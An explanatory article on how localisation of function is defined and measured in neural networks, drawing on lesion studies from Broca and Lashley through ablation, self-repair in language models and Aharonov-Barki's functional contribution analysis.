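# Defining and Measuring Localisation of Function in Neural Networks

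## What it means to say that a function is located in part of a network

Localisation of function is the degree to which one thing a network does depends on a small part of that network. The idea comes from brain science, where nineteenth-century physicians argued over whether speech is located in a particular part of the brain. Researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. People mean several different things when they say that speech sits in a certain fold of the brain, or that one neuron of a model deals with negation. Two careful experimenters can therefore study the same network and disagree about how localised a function is without either having made a mistake.

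### Networks and lesions

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small steps of the same kind. Each step is the work of a neuron, a very loose imitation of a nerve cell. A neuron takes several inputs x₁, x₂, and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

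The result a is the neuron's activation. Each weight belongs to a connection between two neurons and sets how strongly one influences the other. Neurons are usually arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. In a recurrent network, some connections also run backwards, so activity at one moment affects activity later. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the outputs score well on examples. The finished network therefore has no labels showing what each part does.

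Most language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, also contain attention heads. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much to draw on each earlier position and carries information across accordingly. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, which is a point in an n-dimensional "activation space". A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a set of directions spans a subspace. A "unit" here is any part of the network to which someone wants to attribute some of what the network does, whether a neuron, a connection, an attention head, a group of neurons or a direction. A "function" is anything the network does that can be scored.

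In medicine a lesion is damaged tissue, but in an artificial network a lesion, or ablation, is an experiment in which the experimenter removes a unit's normal influence and measures how performance changes. Unlike a physician, the experimenter can then restore the unit and try another, or remove any set of units together.

### Localisation, specialisation and modularity

Take a network with four units, A to D, and two functions, X and Y, and suppose that somebody has already worked out what share of each function rests on each unit. This is a large thing to suppose. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?* (2000), which introduced an algorithm for estimating such shares from the effects of many lesions, call the very nature of a neural element's contribution "quite elusive and ill defined". Granting the numbers for the moment, here is a network with a shared unit:

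| Unit | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 |

Each column shows how localised a function is, and each row shows how specialised a unit is, meaning how few functions it serves. X is completely localised in A, while Y is spread evenly over all four units. A is not specialised, because it carries all of X and a quarter of Y. So "X is located in A" is true, but "A is the X unit" is false if it means that A does nothing else. Units B, C and D are specialised because they serve only Y, even though Y is not localised in any of them.

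Trained networks contain units rather like A. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports "hub" neurons in small networks that classify handwritten digits. These neurons appeared when training included a penalty on large weights, and a single hub contributed heavily to recognising several digits. Without the penalty, the contributions were more even, and some neurons helped the network recognise certain digits but hindered it on others. A share in such a table can therefore be negative.

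The next network has paired units:

| Unit | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 |

Every unit here is fully specialised, but neither function is located in a single unit. The network is also modular, meaning that its functions depend on separable parts, so an experimenter can damage either function and spare the other. Removing A and B destroys X and leaves Y intact, while removing C and D does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It cannot occur in the network with the shared unit. Removing B there harms Y and spares X, but no lesion can harm X without also harming Y, even if X is perfectly localised.

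A network can also be modular when no neuron is specialised. Suppose function X uses a quantity x, function Y uses a quantity y, and two neurons mix these quantities, with activations x + y and x − y. Later layers can recover x as half the sum of the two activations and y as half their difference.

| Unit | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *The same network, cut into directions* | | |
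| Sum of the neurons | 1 | 0 |
| Difference of the neurons | 0 | 1 |

Silencing either neuron damages both functions. Subtracting the two neurons' average from each changes their activations from x + y and x − y to y and −y, which removes x and leaves y intact. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for similar separations in real networks by searching for subspaces whose removal would harm only one function. They could separate syntax from semantics in language models and content from style in vision models, although the functions in each pair used overlapping populations of neurons. They also found sharp double dissociations between tasks in recurrent networks that earlier work had judged to lack modular structure.

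### Broca and Lashley

These confusions are all older than computers. In April 1861 Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital in France, examined a dying man named Leborgne who had been unable to speak for twenty-one years. Leborgne answered every question with "tan", usually said twice. He understood almost everything said to him, could tell the time from a watch, and showed on his fingers how many years he had been in the hospital. He died within the week, and the autopsy revealed a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left side of his brain, where the rear half of the third frontal convolution (a fold of the brain's surface) and much of the surrounding tissue had been destroyed. Loss of speech had been his only symptom for the first ten years, before his right side became paralysed. Broca reasoned that the damage had begun in the frontal lobe, probably in that third fold, and had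 later spread to motor structures.

Broca's conclusions were more careful than their reputation suggests. He thought it extremely probable that articulate speech depends on the frontal lobe, but left open whether it depends on one fold or the whole lobe. He wrote that the greatest obstacle to progress was the "insufficiency and uncertainty of the functional analysis" that had to come before any search for organs. Leborgne had lost the faculty of articulating words but kept a general faculty of language. Broca treated the two as separate because he reasoned that a faculty that can be lost alone must be independent of the rest. But he could not settle whether the lost faculty was a kind of memory for movements or a kind of muscular coordination.

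Even the anatomy is now disputed. In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) studied 134 survivors of strokes in the left frontal lobe. Damage to nearby white matter, the fibres that connect regions, predicted lasting speech problems, and damage to Broca's area added nothing to the prediction. Broca had kept Leborgne's brain whole, so he never saw how deep the lesion went. A scan published in 2007 showed damage to several structures beneath the surface. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues' result concerns impairments that persist for at least three months, and they do not deny that Broca's area takes part in normal speech. A region may well be active in a function that people can recover without it.

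The opposing tradition held that the cerebral hemispheres work as a whole. Its best-known modern defender was the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who trained rats to run mazes and removed parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* (Tizard, 1959) describes an experiment with fifty rats in which Lashley found that the loss in performance was roughly proportional to the amount of tissue destroyed, and that destroying equal amounts did equal harm in any of the main regions. From this he drew the principles of equipotentiality, that any intact part can do what a destroyed part used to do, and mass action, that performance falls with the amount of tissue lost, wherever it is lost.

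Lashley did not claim that everything in the brain works this way. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reports that a rat's habit of choosing between a bright and a dark alley disappeared only after injury to the visual cortex. Destroying the visual cortex also abolished the maze habit, but so did destroying any other area of equal size. Loss of sight does not explain the effect on the maze habit, because blinding trained rats did not affect it, and removing the visual cortex abolished it even in rats that had been blind throughout training. In outline, this is the network with the shared unit, where A is the visual cortex, X is the brightness habit and Y is the maze habit.

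The evidence for mass action has other possible explanations. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov and the psychologist Walter Hunter proposed that a rat finds its way by many cues, such as sight, smell and touch, each with its own place in the cortex. A larger lesion would then remove more cues, so the loss would grow with the damage even though every component was localised. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes another proposal, that the brain stores each memory in several places, so a small lesion leaves some copies untouched. Lashley's blinded rats are evidence against the cue theory, but Tizard notes later experiments that conflict with Lashley's, including one in which blind rats lost little of a maze habit after damage to the visual cortex. The same curve of performance against damage fits a cortex with no specialised parts, a cortex with many, and a cortex with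 spare copies. To choose among them, an experimenter has to break "running the maze" into smaller functions and score those separately.

Lashley came to distrust the question of where psychological functions are localised. He wrote in 1930 that asking it had produced "a meaningless answer", and that one should ask instead how the specialised areas produce behaviour and how they act on one another. This may be too pessimistic, since the answer has a meaning once the question is complete.

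### Four choices

The claim that a function is located in part of a network is incomplete until someone specifies which units to count, how to divide behaviour into functions, what it means to remove a unit, and how to combine the effects of many removals into one contribution per unit.

The choice of units is partly a choice of scale. Lashley's brightness habit was localised at the scale of cortical areas, but within the visual area, rats with larger lesions needed more practice to regain it, as if the habit were spread across that area. Artificial networks offer an even wider range of scales. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) applies brain-imaging procedures to models that generate pictures, and treats a whole linear module, a block of many weights, as one "Unit Neuron". The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion about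 whether a function is localised. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model in which some neurons respond differently to grammatical words such as "the" and to words with content. Ablating one such neuron had a negligible effect on the model's predictions. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output, and so from all the neurons that carried it, harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size.

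The choice of how to divide behaviour is easier to overlook, because it is usually made when somebody picks a test. If we give the network with paired units a single score, the average of its scores on X and Y, each unit carries a quarter of this one function. The function then looks perfectly distributed, although the network has not changed. The difficulty of the test matters too. In Lashley's rats, lesions of more than 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, while lesions of up to half the cortex left a simpler one unaffected. More generally, Tizard points out that abilities such as arithmetic, which neurologists had readily assigned to places in the brain, probably involve many processes that damage can impair separately.

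A stroke destroys neighbouring grey and white matter together, so a deficit caused by damage next to Broca's area could be wrongly attributed to Broca's area itself. Experimenters can remove parts of an artificial network more precisely, but they must still decide what to remove. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues faced this decision in networks whose output neurons also took part in the internal computation. Silencing an output neuron completely would have harmed performance simply because the neuron delivers the network's answer, so they disconnected its activity from the rest of the network and left the output itself in place.

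The rule of combination is needed because units interact. Suppose either of two neurons can do a job alone. Removing just one leaves performance at 100 per cent, but removing both reduces it to zero. If a unit's contribution is the loss from removing it alone, both contributions are zero and the function seems to be located nowhere. A rule that splits the joint loss equally assigns half to each neuron. Both rules describe the same measurements correctly. With N units there are 2ᴺ possible sets to remove, over a thousand for ten units, so any rule that reduces the results to ten numbers must discard information. Brain researchers face a version of this problem in degeneracy, the ability of different systems to produce the same behaviour. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) concludes that some functions may have no area that is both necessary and sufficient.

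### Why the answer matters

Anyone who explains a network by its parts assumes that it has separable functional units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which presents a method for splitting a network's weights into components, states that there would be no such units to find if the network lacked distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. It adds that a network's parameters form one long list of numbers with no obvious division. A reader who is told that something happens in a particular unit needs to know whether other units could do the same work and what else that unit does.

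Predicting the effects of damage also matters in practice, because engineers who delete units to make networks smaller need to know the combined effect of many deletions. They cannot work this out from the effects of single deletions when units can stand in for one another. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues propose pruning a network in the order of its units' contributions, but the safety of this method depends on how accurately those contributions are measured.

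The requirement is strictest when someone wants to change one ability and keep the rest, for instance to stop an image model from drawing one particular concept. This requires modularity, not just localisation. In the network with the shared unit, deleting A removes all of X but also a quarter of Y. The results of Saha and colleagues suggest that modularity may be found in subspaces even where a search through single neurons finds none.

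## What removing one unit shows and what it misses

The most direct way to measure a unit's contribution is to remove the unit and see how much worse the network does. Let N be the set of all units, and let v(S) be the network's performance on function X when only the units in S are intact. The loss from removing unit i is

loss(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

If the loss is large, i is necessary for X in this network, given that every other unit is in place. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, point out that this inference underlies most causal claims about the brain, from early studies of injured patients to modern experiments that switch off chosen cells. The inference is partly justified, because a region can be active during a task without contributing to it, and an intervention can show whether it contributes.

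It does not follow that i computes X or that i is sufficient for X. A neuron that passes part of a picture to the rest of a network may be necessary for recognising a digit without recognising anything itself. The same goes for the transistors that Jonas and Kording disabled one by one in a simulated microprocessor. Sufficiency concerns v({i}), the performance with everything else removed, which the experiment did not measure. If loss(i) is zero, i may still contribute substantially to X.

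### A network with a spare part

Two neurons that can each do a job alone have already illustrated this last point. Adding a third unit that the job always needs makes the gap harder to notice. The resulting three-unit network succeeds at its one function if C is intact and at least one of A and B is intact. Here is its performance under every possible lesion:

| Units removed | Performance |
|---|---|
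| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 0 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 |

Removing A and B together abolishes the function, so C is not sufficient for it, and A and B matter a great deal as a pair. Single lesions don't show this. They give A a score of 0, B a score of 0 and C a score of 1, which makes the function look wholly localised in C. Because these scores add up to 1, the network's full performance, nothing seems to be missing.

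A network in which C does everything and A and B are idle also has single-lesion scores of 0, 0 and 1. The two networks behave differently only when A and B are both removed, so no analysis of single lesions can distinguish them.

Brain injuries are less controlled than experimental lesions, which helps reveal interactions between areas. A patient who has lost only A performs normally, which suggests that A isn't involved, but a large sample will also include patients who have lost both A and B. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, conclude that testing one location at a time is insensitive to such interactions but, with enough data, mostly unbiased. They are more concerned about the problem already seen with Broca's area, where a stroke destroys neighbouring tissues together. Because strokes follow the arteries, collecting more patients repeats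 the error. In a sample of 581 strokes, testing each location separately shifted the apparent site of a function along the branches of the arterial tree. An experimenter working on an artificial network avoids this bias, but must deliberately remove both A and B to see the effect of losing both.

### Effects on intact parts

A lesion can also impair parts that it does not touch. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow described this in 1914 and called it diaschisis. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* defines it as a fall in neural activity, blood flow or metabolism in an intact region connected to the damaged one. For example, large lesions of the visual cortex cause blindness in the opposite half of the visual field. According to *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, the lesions do this partly by disabling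 physically intact visual circuits on the same side, notably the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that detects visual targets and turns the animal towards them. The visual cortex is still necessary for normal sight, but some of the lost performance depended on the colliculus, and mapping function from the lesion alone would wrongly assign that part to the cortex.

This explains a surprising result that J. M. Sprague reported in 1966. Cats with such a cortical lesion partly recovered their ability to respond to things on the blind side after a second operation removed the superior colliculus on the side of the brain opposite the lesion. Cutting the fibres that join the two colliculi also helped. According to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, Sprague hypothesised that each colliculus inhibits the other. In this account, the cortical lesion leaves the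 colliculus on its own side too weak to overcome inhibition from the other, and the second operation removes that inhibition.

In an idealised version with full recovery, where V is the visual cortex and R the opposite colliculus, performance is 1 in the intact animal, 0 without V, and 1 again without both V and R. A single lesion correctly shows that V is necessary while R is present, but V is not necessary once R is removed, because the remaining tissue can then do the task without it. Similar effects have been reported in species other than cats. Xu and colleagues cite patients who ignored one side of space after damage to the parietal lobe, a problem that was reversed by damage to the frontal eye field of the other hemisphere. In rodents, *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* reports that suppressing a frontal area on one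 side caused a bias, and that suppressing it on both sides cancelled the bias. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found pairs of this kind in a small artificial network that plays an arcade game.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long used a stronger design than the single lesion, the double dissociation, which Hans-Lukas Teuber defined in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell objects apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch, this could mean that the temporal lobes are specifically visual, or only that the visual task is easier to disrupt and any damage of that size would impair it first. Teuber therefore required a second patient, with a lesion elsewhere, who fails the touch task and passes the visual one. According to Davies in *Double Dissociation*, the second patient's success at the visual task suggests that vision does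 not depend on the second site, and the failure at the touch task shows that touch is not simply harder to disrupt.

In a standard example from reading, Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a patient, KT, who read every regular word and every invented word correctly but only 47 per cent of irregular words such as "pint" and "comb". Another patient, WB, read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists inferred that the mind contains two reading modules, one that stores whole words and one that applies spelling rules.

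Some apparent double dissociations arise when patients lose different amounts of a single pool of interchangeable units that both tasks use. Suppose a patient who has lost 30 per cent of the pool scores 60 on Task 1 and 90 on Task 2, while a patient who has lost 70 per cent scores 50 and 20. The first patient does better on Task 2 than on Task 1, and the second does the reverse. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. Comparing the two patients' scores on each task can detect it. If scores on both tasks fall as the pool shrinks, the patient with the greater loss cannot outscore the other on either task, so a single pool cannot explain a case in which each patient outscores the other on one task.

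A system can have more than one pool without having separate modules. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that inferring modules from double dissociations has no general justification. In the same year, Tim Shallice listed several kinds of non-modular system that could produce double dissociations, including overlapping processing regions. David Plaut's 1995 network, which translated written words into meanings, is an example. It used feed-forward connections and recurrent connections that cleaned up the result. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones in this network, so they made better use of the recurrent connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more, even though no part of the network was a module for either kind of word.

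Bullinaria regards the disagreement with Plaut as largely one of terminology, and this view has some merit. Plaut's network did have separable parts, but they did not divide the work between concrete and abstract words. In earlier simulations with Nick Chater, Bullinaria had damaged networks with no division of labour and found only single dissociations, in which irregular items were lost before regular ones. Small networks sometimes seemed to produce double dissociations, but in those networks a single neuron could act as a module. Bullinaria's later simulations did, however, produce a strong double dissociation by damaging a fully distributed network, when the irregular words were very common and the regular ones rare. Chance can also produce misleading cases. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett damaged a network with a single route and obtained apparent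 double dissociations from the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who searches many patients for the most striking pair is likely to pick cases from these tails.

In 1994, Martha Farah objected to what she called the locality assumption, that damage to one component leaves the others working as before. In a highly interactive network, the other components will work differently because their inputs have changed. Davies describes a related assumption called subtractivity, which holds that brain damage can remove components or connections but cannot add new ones, and that the intact components keep working as far as the damage allows. Diaschisis and the Sprague effect are reasons to doubt the strictest version of locality.

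Defenders reply that nobody should have taken double dissociation for a proof. Teuber once called it "what is needed for conclusive proof", but Davies argues that the practice relies on inference to the best explanation, like any other science, and never relied on a special rule of logic. On this view, Plaut's network adds a rival explanation but does not refute the method. Researchers must weigh that explanation against separate modules using everything else they know, including where the lesions were. Chater, one of the critics, comes quite close to this position, holding that each case must be judged on its merits.

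Much of the dispute over double dissociations in artificial networks can be settled by specifying which claim is at stake. If modularity means only that an experimenter can damage either function and spare the other, a clean double dissociation demonstrates it. It does not show the stronger claim that the two functions share no machinery. Suppose function X needs unit P, function Y needs unit Q, and both also need at least one of units A and B. Removing P destroys only X and removing Q destroys only Y, which is a perfect double dissociation. Removing A or B alone has no effect, but removing both destroys X and Y, because both functions depend on that shared stage. A double dissociation combines two single lesions, so, like them, it can miss shared units that back each other up.

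### Selective units and important units

Researchers often guess a unit's function from its activity. If a neuron in a vision network responds strongly to pictures of dogs, it is natural to suppose that the network uses it to recognise dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such selective units are the ones whose removal does the most harm. They measured selectivity as

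selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and r is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and a unit that responds to one class alone scores 1. They then silenced units one at a time by holding their activity at zero, in a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and in larger networks trained on photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet).

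A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage its removal caused. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero for the digits, at 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that methods for understanding networks through such units might be misleading.

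Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, answered by measuring accuracy on each class as well as overall. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing selective units tended to cause the largest losses on single classes, although a unit's selectivity was still a poor predictor of the loss in overall accuracy.

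Reporting only each unit's worst-affected class makes function look somewhat more localised, since the largest of 365 changes will always exceed their average. But the damaged classes matched what the units responded to. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. No single unit accounted for all of a class's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the five most damaging units for a class to lower its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and ten to lower it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

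Redundancy among units also complicates the debate about selectivity. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which silences a random fraction of units at each training step. They reasoned that a network could withstand this by copying the same information into several units, but only into as many as the dropout made necessary. As this would predict, networks that had to memorise random labels lost little accuracy until the experimenters had removed about the fraction of units that dropout had silenced in training, and then deteriorated quickly. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos attribute the conflicting results about selectivity to the reliance on single-unit lesions, and note that one study that removed units cumulatively found selectivity beneficial.

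A lesion can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them. Earlier experiments did not separate these questions, so researchers tested the second by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that the networks did not need selective units, and that in some cases learning them impaired performance. A function can therefore be localised in a trained network even when the task does not require it to be.

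### Self-repair in language models

Units that compensate for one another have been studied most thoroughly in large language models. Each layer of these models adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An experimenter can therefore calculate how much a layer adds directly to the score of the model's highest-scoring answer. Removing the layer should lower that score by at least this much, and usually more, because later layers may also have relied on its output.

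McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the reverse in most layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. They tested it on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Some late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the cause.

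Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of model running on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired the other 0.3. Repair was common in later layers, but for the same head it varied widely from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without the head. Up to around 30 per cent of the repair came from a normalisation step that divides the running total by its own size, rather than from a spare unit taking over. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies what is left.

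In the clearest case, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy that name into the answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. The name movers correspond to A in the three-unit network, and the backups correspond to B.

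But do the backups really wait for a failure? McDougall and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), had already traced 39 per cent of the repair in this task to two heads of another kind, which work against the leading answer in the intact model and oppose it less once the name movers are gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal from these core neurons in steps and measured the contribution E of other units further along:

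E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constant "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. The units' contributions mostly followed straight lines. If units switched on only after a failure, their contributions would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight.

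The formula also shows how a unit can look dormant while it is active. For example, a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the intact model, so removing it alone has no effect. Removing the core signal raises the counterweight's contribution to 0.5. It then behaves like a backup, although nothing inside it has switched on. We don't yet know how far this account extends, because the main experiments cover one task and a set of units chosen for their connection with words for truth and falsity. The account partly carried over to the name task, where seven of the ten heads the method could reach fitted a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

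On either account, a unit that scores zero in the intact network may be irrelevant or may be a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activity, the same influence on the output and the same single-lesion effect. They therefore measure each unit's effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen set of other units, and rank the units by the increase. In the three-unit network, B's effect rises from 0 to 1 after A is removed, while an idle unit's effect stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, this method scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

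To check whether any sufficiently damaging lesion would make other units matter more, Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads that did similar damage. The score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a vision model, where compensation also depended on what the removed block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

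The method requires the experimenter to choose in advance which units to remove. For the name task, earlier research had already identified the three name movers. Without that knowledge, an experimenter would face 487,344 possible trios among GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

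## Contribution as the best prediction of combined damage

Nobody can test every trio of heads in GPT-2 small, but experimenters do not have to guess in advance which units back each other up. They can remove many different sets of units, measure performance after each removal, and look for a set of numbers, one per unit, that accounts for all the results. In 2000, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues defined the units' contributions to a function as the numbers that best predict how well the network performs it with any combination of units missing.

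### The definition

Write each experiment as a list m with one entry per unit, 1 if the unit is intact and 0 if the experimenter has lesioned it. Let pₘ be performance after that lesion divided by the performance of the intact network. If unit i has contribution cᵢ, the contributions of the intact units add up to

m·c = m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + m_N c_N

A curve f converts this sum into a predicted performance. The definition selects the contributions and the curve together, as the pair that minimises the average squared error over all 2ᴺ possible lesions:

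E = (1/2ᴺ) Σₘ [f(m·c) − pₘ]²

Contributions may be negative, but their absolute values must add up to 1, which puts different functions on the same scale. The curve must be smooth and never fall, so a larger surviving sum never predicts worse performance. Repeating the calculation for each function gives the columns of the contribution matrix, the table of every unit's contribution to every function.

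The function f is curved because the effects of lesions rarely add up. The name movers and backups in GPT-2 small are one example, although Gong and colleagues found that the separate losses from a random set of eleven heads did roughly add up. A curved f can account for some of these interactions. For the two neurons that can each do a job alone, contributions of ½ each predict every result perfectly if f rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to ½, then stays flat. Both neurons have a positive contribution because both matter, and f is flat above ½ because the network does the job as well with one of them as with both.

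### Finding the contributions

Calculating E exactly would take 2ᴺ experiments, so the algorithm uses a sample of lesions. It starts with random contributions, unless the experimenter has a better guess, then alternates between two steps.

1. Hold c fixed and find f. The algorithm sorts the lesions by m·c and fits the best non-decreasing sequence of values to their measured performances, a procedure called isotonic regression. Wherever performance falls as the sum rises, the procedure replaces the conflicting values by their average. A smoothing spline then turns the resulting staircase into a smooth curve.
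2. Hold f fixed and improve c. The algorithm trains a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, with the entries of m as its inputs, the contributions as its weights and f(m·c) as its output. Training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the measured performance. The algorithm then rescales the contributions so that their absolute values again add up to 1.

It stops when the error settles or after a set number of rounds.

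For example, suppose a round on the three-unit network, which needs C and at least one of A and B, starts with contributions of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. Removing A or B leaves a sum of 0.6 and full performance, but removing C leaves a sum of 0.8 and no performance. A curve that never falls cannot pass through these points, so isotonic regression predicts the average performance, 2/3, for all three lesions. This is too high for the loss of C and too low for the loss of A or B, so the perceptron step raises C's weight and lowers the other two. Once C's contribution is larger than either of the others, a suitable f correctly predicts performance after every lesion.

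### Testing the predictions

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a network of ten neurons that they built to mislead simpler methods. Neurons 1 to 6 were active by default. They measured performance as the activity of neuron 10, which also fed back into the network. Neurons 4 to 6 were partly redundant. Neurons 2 and 3 acted as a switch, since neuron 8 could respond to its inputs only when both were on.

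The algorithm learned from 64 of the 1,024 possible lesions and converged after ten rounds. Some of the 64 were light, removing each neuron with a probability of at most 20 per cent, and others were severe, with a probability above 90 per cent. On a separate set of 230 lesions of all severities, predicted and actual performance correlated at 0.9978. Of the two older methods, single lesions did not reveal the importance of neurons 4 to 6, and measuring how closely each neuron's activity followed performance attributed a large contribution to neuron 9, which had no significant effect on performance. The new algorithm avoided both errors and detected the slight effect of the feedback from neuron 10.

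A harder test used networks that had been evolved rather than designed to control simulated creatures. In this artificial evolution, the best performers of each generation supply the next with recombined and slightly altered copies of their weights. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes a typical experiment. A creature lives for 150 steps on a 30-by-30 grid with poison scattered everywhere and food in one corner, and its fitness is the food it eats minus the poison. After thousands of generations, the networks usually contained a "command neuron" that switched the creature from searching for the food zone to foraging inside it as soon as it had eaten something.

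Aharonov-Barki and colleagues analysed three such controllers, whose workings they already understood in outline. The command neuron received a high contribution in all three. The motor neurons received contributions near zero in one creature, which had a position sensor and did not need signals from them to keep track of what it was doing. They received substantial contributions in the other two, which relied on motor feedback for their memory. Over 100 test lesions for each controller, predicted and actual performance correlated at 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967.

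The group later renamed the method functional contribution analysis. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) found that it predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single-lesion scores did. They also applied it to individual connections and identified a backbone of connections that performed most of a controller's function.

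### Where one sum per lesion is not enough

Accurate prediction in these networks does not guarantee it in others. Restoring a unit raises m·c if its contribution is positive and lowers it if its contribution is negative, whichever other units are lesioned. Because f never decreases, predicted performance cannot fall in the first case or rise in the second. No choice of c and f can therefore exactly describe a unit that helps in some lesioned networks and harms in others.

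A negative contribution can account for the idealised version of Sprague's cats, in which removing the visual cortex V abolishes vision on one side and also removing the opposite colliculus R restores it. If removing R alone does no harm, contributions of 0.6 for V and −0.4 for R predict every condition correctly. The contributions of the remaining regions sum to −0.4 when only V is removed and to at least 0 in every other condition, so f only needs to rise between −0.4 and 0.

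Contributions work poorly for the rodents whose bias disappeared once both frontal areas were disabled. In an idealised version, performance is 1 with both sides intact, 0 with either one missing and 1 with both missing, so removing the left side lowers performance if the right is present and raises it if the right is absent. The best predictions from contributions have an average squared error of 1/6, only modestly better than the 1/4 from guessing ½ every time. The contributions (½, ½), (−½, −½) and (½, −½) all achieve this error, so we cannot tell from them what either side does.

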